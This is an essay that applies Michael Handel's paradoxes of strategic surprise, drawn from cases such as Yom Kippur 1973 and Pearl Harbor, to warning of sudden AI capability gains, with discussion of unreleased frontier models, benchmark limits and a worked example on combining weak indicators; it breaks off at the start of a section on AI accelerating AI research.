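# Michael Handel's paradoxes of strategic surprise and the warning of sudden AI capability gains

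## What did Michael Handel argue about surprise attack?

Strategic surprise is an event that overturns a decision maker's core assumptions and catches them unprepared. In the study of war, it usually means an attack that opens a war, such as the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941 or the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. The victims of such attacks often had good evidence of what was coming, and scholars have long tried to explain why they were still surprised. Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy at the U.S. Naval War College who died in 2001, worked on this puzzle for much of his career and gave a pessimistic answer in the form of a set of paradoxes. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar puzzle about capability jumps, which are gains in what AI systems can do that are much larger or earlier than informed observers expected from the prior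 trend.

Most readers know Handel for his books on Clausewitz and Sun Tzu, but he was also a founding editor of the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz 2024) counts him among the early leaders of intelligence studies, a field that owed much of its energy to the shock of the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Three of his texts matter most here. *Perception, Deception and Surprise* (Handel 1976) uses that war as its case, and *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (Handel 1977) connects the case to a general argument. The third is a 1984 article, "Intelligence and the Problem of Strategic Surprise". An essay of that title opens *Paradoxes of Strategic Intelligence*, the volume that Richard Betts and Thomas Mahnken edited in his honor.

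Handel borrowed some of his vocabulary. A strategic warning is a judgment, delivered to those who can act, that a strategic surprise may be coming. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter divided the information behind such judgments into signals and noise. A signal is a piece of information that really points to the coming event. Noise is irrelevant or misleading information that nobody can tell apart from signals at the time. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, summarizes her view that intelligence services receive too many reports before an attack and can sort them only in hindsight. Wohlstetter also thought that concrete warnings of Pearl Harbor had been lacking. By contrast, later studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 war found reliable warning intelligence that the victims had misinterpreted, according to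 INSS (2025), the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies.

### October 1973

Israel depended on warning more than most states do. Its army consisted mainly of reservists, who needed time to reach their units, and its vital areas lay close to its borders. *Surprise Attack*, a study by an Israeli colonel (Chorev, 1996), reports that the 1973 war plans assumed more than 48 hours' notice because the director of military intelligence had promised the general staff enough time for an orderly call-up. After the war, a government commission of inquiry found no grounds for such a guarantee.

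By early October the Egyptian army was massing along the Suez Canal and the Syrian army opposite the Golan Heights, both in full view of Israeli observers. Israeli intelligence also knew that Soviet advisers' families were leaving Syria, which its director found hard to explain. Because the Israeli air force had shot down 12 Syrian warplanes on September 13, analysts took the Syrian build-up for a precaution against an Israeli attack. They took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise, which was a reasonable guess. Zaki Shalom recalls in The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* that Egypt had held such exercises almost every year, and that each had caused some alarm in Israel but no attack had followed.

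These readings rested on a belief that Israelis later called "the conception". The belief was that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to offset Israel's air superiority and strike deep inside the country, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli intelligence therefore expected no attack before about 1975. In July 1973 Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, predicted no general war for ten years. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had stopped waiting for the aircraft. He planned to take a limited strip of Sinai under the cover of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles and turn a modest military gain into a political one. Because he did not intend to fight a full war, an estimate of whether Egypt could win one was irrelevant.

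On October 5 Dayan approved the highest alert for the regular army and the air force but did not call up the reserves. That night Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who was working for Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, warned that war would come the next day. Israel began to mobilize. Its leaders expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m. They had also turned down a pre-emptive air strike that morning, in Handel's view mainly because Israel feared losing the support of the United States, its only ally. Gat relates that Israel held back its armor in Sinai until too late, for fear that Egypt would mistake a move forward for preparations to attack.

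In the days before the war, however, the army sent its 7th Armored Brigade to the Golan, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177, even though military intelligence still judged that no war was intended. Gat credits this step, and the move of a reserve brigade to a more forward camp during an alert earlier that year, with saving the Golan Heights. The commanders could make this decision without knowing Syria's intentions, because they looked at the forces Syria had put on the border and asked what would happen if it attacked.

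### The paradoxes

Handel examined these difficulties in 1977 through three "noise levels", by which he meant kinds of background noise in the environment, and summed up his pessimism in five paradoxes, three in the theoretical part of the article and two in the case study of the war. Together with points he made about the volume of information and about repeated alerts, his argument runs to seven:

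1. Nobody can separate signals from noise in advance. True and false reports look alike before the event, so analysts have to treat them alike.
2. More information is harder to process. Each new report takes time to sort and may itself be noise; Handel saw no necessary direct correlation between the amount of information available and the prevention of surprise.
3. The riskier an attack, "the less likely it seems, and the less risky it becomes", in the words that Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, quotes and calls Handel's risk paradox.
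4. Quiet periods hide preparations. A long calm accustoms observers to peaceful routine, and an enemy can get ready for war behind it.
5. People question a trusted agency less. The better its record, the fewer people check its next judgment, and the more damage a mistake can do.
6. Alerts dull alertness. Every mobilization that no attack follows makes the next one count for less, and Handel warned in particular against relaxing during frequent mobilizations.
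7. Warnings can negate themselves. A warned state mobilizes, the enemy delays or cancels the attack, and afterwards nobody can show that the warning was right.

Most of these are easy to find in the Israeli case. The general staff relied on the promise of 48 hours because, as Chorev points out, nobody outside the intelligence community had the knowledge and experience to test it. American officials also trusted Israeli intelligence. They asked Israel about the deployments on both fronts, heard that they looked threatening but were probably defensive, and did not pursue the matter. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said during the war that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves", according to The Cairo Review.

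Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence who had made the promise, later defended himself with an argument about quiet periods. He described a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that predicts peace. After thousands of days the blue parrot has been right every time, and Zeira asked which one you would believe. The story proves less than he wanted. The blue parrot's record comes almost entirely from days when nobody needed a warning, and because it always gives the same answer, it would have the same record whether or not it knew anything about Egypt.

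The signal was often in plain sight, so the word "noise" in the first paradox is misleading, because it suggests a true report buried under false ones. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Gat writes, American satellites could see the whole Iraqi build-up, and both Washington and Kuwait took it for pressure in a quarrel over an oil field. Stalin read the German divisions on his border in 1941 partly as a bargaining move and partly as a defense against the Soviet Union. An army on a border could mean an exercise, a bluff, a defensive precaution or an invasion, and counting its tanks more exactly does little to help an analyst decide which. The paradox about volume is therefore more plausible than it first sounds, because ten more pieces of evidence won't settle the matter if each fits every hypothesis about equally well.

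The risk paradox depends on the victim's disbelief, since recklessness does not by itself make an attack safe. A weak state plans an operation that would fail against an alert defender. The stronger state gets some evidence of the plan, assumes its own forces would be ready, concludes that the enemy would be mad to try, and dismisses the report. Its forces are therefore unprepared, and the attack meets little resistance. Wirtz gives the example of Cuba. In September 1962 the CIA predicted in an estimate that the Soviet Union would not place missiles on the island because it would be too risky. Nikita Khrushchev sent them anyway, against the repeated warnings of his own advisers.

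The chain of steps draws heavily on Wirtz, who admires the paradox but complains that Handel never fully set out its causal links or explained how victims contribute to their own defeat. The paradox also applies only to the opening attack, because the victim's disbelief lowers the risk of that attack but not of the war that follows. Japan surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, then lost the battle of Midway six months later, when American intelligence had deprived it of surprise.

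### Was surprise inevitable?

Handel was also pessimistic because a warning of attack rests on two estimates that are hard to make: what the enemy can do and what it intends. Intentions may exist only in the head of one ruler, who can change them at the last minute. Analysts can count weapons, but a count does not show how well an army will use them, so they also look at its past performance. In 1973, Israel judged the Arab armies partly by how badly they had fought between 1967 and 1970. Its errors about capabilities and intentions then reinforced each other. Because Israel had decided that Egypt could not cross the canal successfully, it paid little attention to Sadat's threats to do so.

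A state could try to escape the problem by responding to every threatening capability, whatever it believes about intentions, but this is expensive. Israel could not keep its reservists, the bulk of its army, in uniform for months, so it had to wait for evidence of intention, which arrives late and which people misread. Even an accurate analyst could not fully solve this problem, so Handel offered his lessons as a way to reduce the effects of surprise, not as a foolproof guarantee against it. Some later scholars, Ariel Levite first among them, instead blame surprise on avoidable failures of intelligence or policy.

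The historical record at first seems to support Handel. Gat, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University who wrote after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, lists thirteen attempts at strategic surprise at the start of twentieth-century wars, from the Japanese attack on Russia in 1904 to the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He maintains that the list is complete and that every attempt succeeded. Surprises in the middle of a war have a mixed record, which he attributes to armies being more ready when they are already fighting. He concludes, awkwardly for his own field, that closed minds and groupthink may be real but cannot explain why some surprises at the start of wars succeed and others fail, since none of them failed.

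One objection is that the list may contain only attacks that were likely to succeed, since an attacker who sees that the victim is ready can wait or give up, and the attack is never recorded. Gat is unconvinced. He answers that historians know twentieth-century wars well, so they are unlikely to have missed failed attacks. Even if attackers can wait, he finds it "nothing less than mind-boggling" that every decision to go ahead ended in success.

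His answer covers launched attacks that historians forgot, but not planned attacks that were never launched. Suppose, for illustration, that states plan 40 surprise attacks in a century. In 27 cases the victim notices and mobilizes, and the attacker calls off the attack. The other 13 attacks go ahead against unready victims and all succeed. Someone who studies only the wars will find that every attack succeeded, although warning prevented about two thirds of the planned attacks. If attackers are good at telling when a victim is unprepared, we should expect a perfect record, and that record is very little evidence of how often victims notice in time.

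The number of canceled attacks is unknown, and Handel's paradox of the self-negating warning explains why it is so hard to find out. The more weight one gives to Handel's claim that good warnings erase the evidence for themselves, the less Gat's record can support Handel's claim that surprise is inevitable. Gat's figures do show a narrower but still worrying pattern, in which the victim was never ready enough to prevent surprise once an attacker had decided to go ahead, even where troops had been standing on the border for weeks.

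They also count against Handel's claim that the stronger side lacks the incentive to resort to surprise. The list includes the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which Moscow passed off as a Warsaw Pact exercise, and the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. Both attackers were stronger than their victims, so the victims could not have dismissed an attack as suicidal. Wirtz proposes a milder version, in which weaker parties are only more likely to attempt operations that need surprise to succeed. That seems right, and it means that the risk paradox describes only some surprise attacks. In others, the victim simply mistakes an invasion for a bluff or an exercise.

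Counting each case as a success or a failure also hides differences between cases. Gat lists October 1973 as a success for the attackers like any other, although Israel had a warning from Marwan and a hundred extra tanks on the Golan, and those tanks changed the course of the war there. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and 1973 clearly belongs in the middle. Gat ends up close to this view. He thinks states should keep trying to obtain specific warnings, never rely on getting them, and always have enough in place to prevent a collapse.

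Gat also gives the best counterexample to a strict reading of Handel, though it falls just outside the century Handel wrote about. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the familiar conditions for surprise were all present. Russia disguised its deployment as a large exercise, the Ukrainian authorities took it for coercion that would stop short of war, and all but one of the experts Gat heard in Israel agreed with them. American intelligence nonetheless announced that an invasion was imminent and gave a date, which Russia then postponed by two days. The American government has not disclosed how it knew. Gat suspects a source high in the Russian leadership, because circumstantial evidence was unlikely to yield so exact a date.

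The Americans therefore separated the signal from the noise, publicly and before the invasion. Their warning also did not negate itself, because Russia invaded anyway and everyone could see that the Americans had been right. If Gat is correct about the source, though, their success depended on rare access to the attacker's intentions, and better analysis of troop movements would not have reproduced it. The same warning did not convince the Ukrainian authorities, who still expected Russia to stop short of war.

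## How far does a jump in AI capability resemble a surprise attack?

Handel also studied technological surprise, in a 1980 chapter called "Avoiding Political and Technological Surprise in the 1980s" and a long 1987 article, "Technological Surprise in War". Technological surprise is surprise at a new capability, or at its timing, owner or use, and it can happen without an attack. One of Handel's cases was chaff, the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse enemy radar. In the Second World War the Germans knew the science behind chaff and had tested a similar weapon, but stopped work because they feared the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The British went ahead with their own version and used it against German radar.

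*Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies study of the U.S. Army's research programs, quotes Handel's judgment that this "ostrich-like irrational policy" caused Germany to lose the defensive battle over its own territory. Handel concluded from the case that a state should assume its enemy knows as much as it does. Science works the same way everywhere, he reasoned, so more than one side will develop any important weapon that can be developed.

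This rule is more hopeful than most of what Handel wrote about surprise attack. An engineer can learn a good deal about what a rival might build by finding out what works in their own lab, whereas an Israeli analyst in 1973 could not learn what Sadat intended by studying Israel. The rule helps less when a rival with different resources takes a different approach. Handel warned in 1977 against projecting one's own doctrine onto the enemy, and American policymakers made a similar mistake about Chinese AI.

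### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an internationally competitive AI model. R1 is the main example in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper that cites Handel and extends the study of surprise beyond war. The paper defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. The development must also surprise someone who makes policy in the area, so a result that surprises only scientists does not count.

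They sort these surprises by the point in a technology's life at which they occur:

- A new discovery emerges, as penicillin did in 1928.
- A known possibility arrives early. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years before American intelligence expected it.
- People find a new use for something familiar, such as the hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine use to drop grenades.
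- A technology spreads faster than rules and habits can adapt, like the smartphone.
- Side effects appear much later, as with asbestos.
- Several technologies combine. The internet reached ordinary people only once they had personal computers and phones.

A jump in AI capability most often surprises people by its timing. The leaders of AI companies have long forecast that AI would one day far surpass people in almost every field, so the open question for most observers is when this will happen.

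Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers react to it. This makes the definition awkward, because a government that dismissed a dangerous development could then claim that no strategic surprise had occurred, even though such dismissal is one of the failures that the study of surprise is supposed to explain.

R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that academic publications, patents and international commercial activity had all shown China's progress as it happened. In their view, officials missed it because they did not talk often enough to the university and company researchers following it. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not say which officials misjudged China or what those officials had read, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

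The officials also wrongly assumed, as many outside observers did, that a country without the most advanced AI chips could not keep up. U.S. export controls had reduced China's access to these chips, and Chinese engineers responded by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades but did it less as computing power got cheaper. The episode shows that engineers can make up for some of a chip shortage in other ways, but not that chips are unimportant.

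Israel had made much the same mistake in 1973, when it assumed that Egypt would wait for better aircraft. In each case, observers assumed that the rival needed something it lacked, and they stopped looking for ways it could manage without it.

### Who knows, and who decides?

Langan Riekhof and Lin list China's DeepSeek as a perpetrator of surprise, alongside Japan at Pearl Harbor and al-Qaeda. They write that in most such cases the perpetrator had malicious intent and meant to catch a rival off guard. The comparison does not fit their own account of DeepSeek, in which a company released a product and the evidence was public. They also say that technological surprises can happen without anyone intending them, which seems to describe the release of DeepSeek's R1 model better.

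Definitions of surprise from the study of war leave little room for events that are not attacks. The article *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes Richard Betts's definition, in which the victim does not appreciate "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". The article also discusses upheavals that were not attacks, such as the Iranian revolution of 1979, which overthrew the Shah, on whom Washington had relied to limit Soviet influence in the Persian Gulf. A jump in AI capability can resemble either kind of event, depending on who knows about it beforehand. The table compares an attack with three kinds of jump.

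| | Surprise attack | A rival state's hidden advance | A company's unreleased model | A gain that surprises its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the moment? | The attacker | The rival, when it reveals or uses the advance | The company, when it releases the model | Nobody |
| Who conceals it? | The attacker | The rival | The company, at least in part | Nobody, at first |
| Can anyone call it off? | Yes, until the last minute | The use, but not the knowledge | The release, but not the capability | Only by not training the model |
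| Is there one date? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who is caught out? | The victim and its allies | Rival governments | Governments and the public | The developers, then everyone else |

A jump in AI capability has no single date, so it is hard to say when a warning would come too late. Developers may notice a capability some weeks after training produces it, outsiders may hear of it months later, and the first serious misuse may come later still. The advantage a jump gives also lasts longer than that of a surprise attack. Wirtz notes that the first wave of Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor met almost no resistance, but that Japan had lost 29 aircraft by the time the second wave left about two hours later. A capability still works after its victims learn of it, and other developers may copy it. A late warning is therefore worth more for a jump than for an attack, because people can still prepare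 for most of the consequences.

A rival state's hidden advance is the closest of the three to what Handel studied. In the 1970s the United States began a highly classified program to build aircraft that Soviet radar could not detect, and the resulting F-117 played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War. A government could likewise keep an AI system secret, mislead other states about it and choose when to use it. Its rivals would then have to estimate its capabilities and intentions, as Israel had to estimate Egypt's in 1973. They would probably find the capabilities harder to estimate than Israel did, because they could not observe a trained model the way Israel could observe the Egyptian army across the Suez Canal.

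Companies that hold back models have different motives. More than two dozen people who know of the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. In August 2026 Anthropic had already disclosed an internal "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 improved on its predecessor by less than Mythos, the company's strongest model line, had improved on an earlier model that year, so an unreleased model is not always a big jump.

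Outsiders are in a position rather like that of an attacker's victim, because a small group knows something important that they don't, although neither company is attacking them. Encouragingly, a member of that group can tell them directly, as Anthropic did in its risk report and as Mills's sources did without permission to be named, so they don't have to work out the truth from indirect signs. But models can cause harm before they are released. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

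A jump in capability least resembles a surprise attack when it surprises its own developers. According to Mills's sources, recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers at both companies. Even a spy at the highest level of the laboratory could not have warned of such a result, because there was no plan to steal. Handel's advice to pay more attention to intentions does not help either. Forecasters can only estimate what the next model will be able to do, and the developers' measurements may be poor. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

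The evidence for this last kind of jump is weaker than for the others. "Shocked" describes how unnamed people felt, and Mills does not report what they had predicted. Someone who expected a result in two years and got it in one might use the same word as someone who had thought it impossible.

### The risk paradox without an attacker

In Handel's risk paradox, the victim's disbelief makes a risky attack safer. Wirtz applies it to October 7, 2023, when Hamas sent about 4,000 raiders from Gaza into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence reportedly had the invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan, and soldiers watching the border kept reporting that Hamas was rehearsing how to break through. Days before the attack, Israeli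 intelligence still judged that Hamas could breach the barrier in at most a few places, but Hamas breached it in about 30.

The officials who dismissed these reports mostly accepted that they were accurate. They thought Hamas was too weak to carry out the plan, and they would have been right if the Israeli army had been alert. But the units on the border were at half strength because of a Jewish holiday and the Sabbath, and the officials had not considered what Hamas could do with almost nobody in its way. Wirtz's account fits the paradox closely, because Israel's confidence in its own strength kept it from preparing, which gave the plan a chance.

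This loop requires an attacker too weak to succeed against a prepared opponent. Capability jumps do not require one, and the stronger side often produces them. Wirtz notes that American officials hoped the atomic bombs of 1945 would shock Japan into surrender, but kept preparing to invade in case the bombs did not. Today the most powerful known unreleased AI models belong to two of the leading companies.

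Disbelief can help a surprise attack succeed, but it does not usually make a jump in AI capability easier. If Israel had believed the Jericho Wall plan, the attack would probably have failed. By contrast, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years, and the proof would be just as valid if everyone had expected it. Disbelief inside a laboratory may even make a jump less likely, because a company that thinks a result is out of reach has little reason to spend money on it.

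Competition between states is a partial exception. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, surprised Americans largely because they thought the Soviet Union too backward to launch one first, and they underestimated DeepSeek because it was short of chips. A government that thinks a rival cannot catch up may do less to slow it down or stay ahead, so its disbelief could help the rival a little. The effect is still much weaker than in a surprise attack, where disbelief can leave a border half defended.

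The disbelief itself does carry over to AI, and so does its main harm, which is that people fail to prepare. Judgments of what is plausible in AI can also change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

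The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward in the same month in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributing forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group is known for "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, yet these forecasters still found that they had underestimated the pace of progress.

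The October 7 attack proved the Israeli assessment wrong, but no event has yet done the same for the older AI forecasts, and the newer ones may be too early. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid AI progress, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

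Military history gives some support to this caution. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, examined four Russian weapons first used in the war against Ukraine, including hypersonic missiles and a glide bomb, and found that some performed worse than analysts had expected and others better. Tracy argues that new weapons frequently disappoint and usually come to seem normal once armies have used them, though nuclear weapons are a clear exception. Four weapons are limited evidence about AI, but they are a reminder that forecasters can also be surprised when a new capability has less effect than they expected.

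Erdil's view is also quite different from the disbelief that Wirtz describes. A one-in-five chance of such a large change in about two years is easily high enough to justify preparing for it. Israel's mistake was that it apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack from Gaza. As a former Israeli national security adviser put it, "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible".

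### When releases slow down

Handel's paradox of quiet concerns the long calm that lulls a victim before an attack. The equivalent in AI would be a period when companies release few new models and observers conclude that progress has slowed.

The number of releases can be a misleading measure of AI progress, as OpenAI's Astra model shows. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical capabilities for cyberattacks. By early September, the company had decided that Astra did reach its "critical" threshold. It announced a broad release but at first limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anyone counting releases would have mistaken a delay caused by the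 model's capabilities for a sign of weakness.

A lull is evidence of slow progress only if lulls are more common when progress is slow than when it is fast. That was probably a fair assumption when companies released their best models as soon as they could, but it is a poor one when they delay models because they are dangerous. They may also have commercial reasons for delay. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, while trying to convince investors that business was good and governments that the risks were acceptable. A lull is therefore weak evidence in either direction, since a company with nothing new to offer will also go quiet.

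The psychological half of Handel's paradox fits the events of 2026 less well. OpenAI announced the Astra delay and gave its reason, and Anthropic described Model 2 in a public report, so people who followed the companies' statements had little quiet to get used to. That could change, since Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that and also said less about their internal work, outsiders would see a long quiet period even if the models were improving quickly.

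## Does more information about AI progress give better warning?

People who fear such a silence usually ask for more information: more tests of new models, more disclosure by companies and more people following the results. Two of Handel's paradoxes, which together make up the noise paradox, suggest that this would not be enough. The first is that nobody can tell signals from noise in advance, and the second is that more reports may only add noise.

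### How information becomes noise

Problems start when an organization collects more information than it can sort. *Intelligence and Surprise* (Markam, 1993), written by a U.S. Navy officer who had taken Handel's course on the subject, describes an intelligence source that gathered and processed its material promptly but overloaded the Navy's communications. Officers often received urgent reports hours after an event was over, and nobody could read everything during the event. Many became reluctant to request the source, although they admitted they needed what it provided.

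AI could take over much of this sorting. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) expects it to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise. The data are often inadequate because rivals corrupt them or secrecy rules keep them separate, and people can still misread or politicize the data they have.

Misreading is most damaging when information is ambiguous, because people tend to fit it to what they already believe. Before the raid on Pearl Harbor, watch officers dismissed sightings of submarines and aircraft because they thought they were at peace. Correct beliefs can also mislead. Wirtz writes that before the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts had information that North Vietnam and its Viet Cong allies planned to start a popular revolt in the South. Most of them dismissed it because they judged, correctly,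 that southerners would not rebel. The attackers had misjudged the South, so the analysts' more accurate view of it led them to the wrong conclusion about what the attackers would do.

The signals look obvious afterwards. Some weeks before Pearl Harbor, Navy analysts in Washington decrypted a message asking the Japanese consul in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in the harbor on a grid. They put it in a routine summary, and senior officers did not forward it to the Pacific Fleet. Historians now call it the "bomb plot" message, but its purpose was less clear at the time, since a navy wants to know where a rival's ships are whether or not it plans to bomb them. Wohlstetter described a signal before the event as "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

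Wirtz adds that after a surprise, investigators can generally find accurate evidence, or even an eerily good analysis, somewhere in the system. Such finds prove less than they seem to, because if an agency files enough reports, a few will match whatever happens. The same is true of blog posts about AI. It is more useful to ask whether anyone had a reason beforehand to prefer the report that turned out to be right.

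### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Ariel Levite thought this pessimism went too far. His 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, where American codebreakers had learned enough about Japan's plan that the U.S. fleet could wait in ambush. Levite argued that the Americans had good signals before Midway but not before Pearl Harbor, so better information does prevent surprise. Markam also cites Levite's stronger claim that policymakers who perceive a threat accurately cannot suffer a strategic surprise.

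The stronger claim is partly true by definition. In a passage quoted in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, Levite defines strategic surprise as an actor's sudden realization that it has been operating on a mistaken perception of a threat. An actor that perceives the threat accurately can't be surprised in this sense, but can still be unprepared.

Something close to this happened in Israel, according to *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995), which draws on the declassified report of the Israeli commission of inquiry. On September 24, 1973, the general in charge of the northern front told Dayan and the general staff that Syrian armor was massing at an unprecedented rate. Dayan visited the Golan two days later, and the information convinced him that a limited Syrian attack was an immediate danger. But Israel's military leaders kept their low opinion of what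 the Arab armies could do, which Ben-Zvi mainly blames for the inadequate response.

Richard Betts disagreed with Levite's book in a review, *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). He generally argued that intelligence services had often given adequate warning of the great surprise attacks, and that the larger problem was political leaders not believing it.

Levite's comparison doesn't easily answer Betts, because the two battles differed in more than intelligence. By June 1942 the United States had been at war for six months, and nobody doubted that Japan might attack. As Markam emphasizes, Admiral Nimitz, the fleet's commander, also understood how his codebreakers worked and trusted them.

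Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, examined the same two battles in a 2013 book, which two reviewers summarize differently. The reviewer for Air University Press reports that specific tactical intelligence was missing at Pearl Harbor and present at Midway, while a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly writes that information was available in both cases. Under either account, commanders' readiness to listen may also have mattered, so Midway is weak evidence that information was enough by itself.

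It is good evidence against a strict version of the noise paradox, though. The Americans could separate the signal from the noise before the battle because their evidence came from the attacker's own messages. Such messages are far more likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't, whereas an army on a border is common in both cases. Outsiders who watch AI companies rarely get evidence of that quality. They mostly rely on many weak indicators, which they track because a change in them may precede the event.

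### Twenty weak indicators

Suppose an analyst tracks 20 independent indicators of a capability jump. Each has a 5% chance of signaling a jump in a quarter when none is coming, and a 40% chance of doing so before a jump.

Suppose an analyst watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of firing falsely, and raises the alarm if any one of them fires. The chance of a false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 indicators it would be 92%. Each added indicator makes false alarms more common even though it carries real information, which illustrates the noise paradox.

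Now suppose the alarm needs at least four indicators to fire. If each fires with probability p, the chance of an alarm is

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3.

With p = 0.05, false alarms fall to about 1.6%, and with p = 0.4 the analyst still catches about 98% of real jumps. The rule works because an average of one indicator fires in a quiet quarter and eight fire before a jump, so four is a good threshold.

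More information now helps, because with 50 such indicators and a threshold of eight, false alarms drop to about 0.3% and the analyst misses almost nothing. The paradox that more information makes warning worse therefore holds when people react to each item separately, but not when they weigh the items together.

Handel came close to proposing this remedy himself. He advised states to develop elaborate criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as troop concentrations, communication patterns, the behavior of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilization in more than one enemy country. Israel had evidence of several of these in October 1973. Its analysts found separate innocent explanations for the Syrian and Egyptian build-ups, but did not ask how likely it was that both explanations were true in the same week.

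The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the two rates. An army can at least study past mobilizations to estimate them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, that AI forecasting lacks a stock of resolved forecasts for checking its methods. Nobody has seen enough capability jumps to say how often a given indicator appears before one.

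A more serious weakness is that the remedy works only if the indicators are independent. Suppose the 20 indicators fall into five groups of four, and the members of each group always fire together. A threshold of four then gives no protection, because one group can reach it alone.

| Indicators and rule | False alarms | Real jumps caught |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 5% | 40% |
| 20 independent, any one fires | 64% | over 99.9% |
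| 20 independent, at least four fire | 1.6% | 98% |
| Five groups of four, at least four fire | 23% | 92% |
| Five groups of four, at least eight fire | 2.3% | 66% |
| All 20 always fire together | 5% | 40% |

The analyst can raise the threshold to eight, so that two groups must agree, but then misses a third of real jumps. If all 20 indicators move together, they give the analyst no more information than one would.

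AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are closer to the lower half of this table. Sarma and colleagues report that developers' training data have contaminated widely used tests, so models may have seen the questions before. One large collection of web pages can contain questions from many tests, so several scores can rise together without a real gain in ability. Companies also compete on the same tests and train their models to do well on them.

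Real gains can go unnoticed for a related reason. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they can barely rise. Tests of similar difficulty are likely to saturate at around the same time, and then they all stop registering improvement just as the models become more capable. Anthropic had this problem with its unreleased Model 2.

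Forecasts also share errors. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the signal, but warn that all the methods have significant limitations. Many forecasters also read the same news and one another's forecasts, so agreement among the three methods is probably weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The RAND study recommends combining many imperfect signals instead of looking for one definitive measure, which is sound advice provided the signals can go wrong for different reasons.

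### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains is how much AI accelerates AI research. If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better AI can help them more, and progress may no longer follow its old trend. In October and November 2026, outsiders got an unusual amount of evidence about this acceleration.

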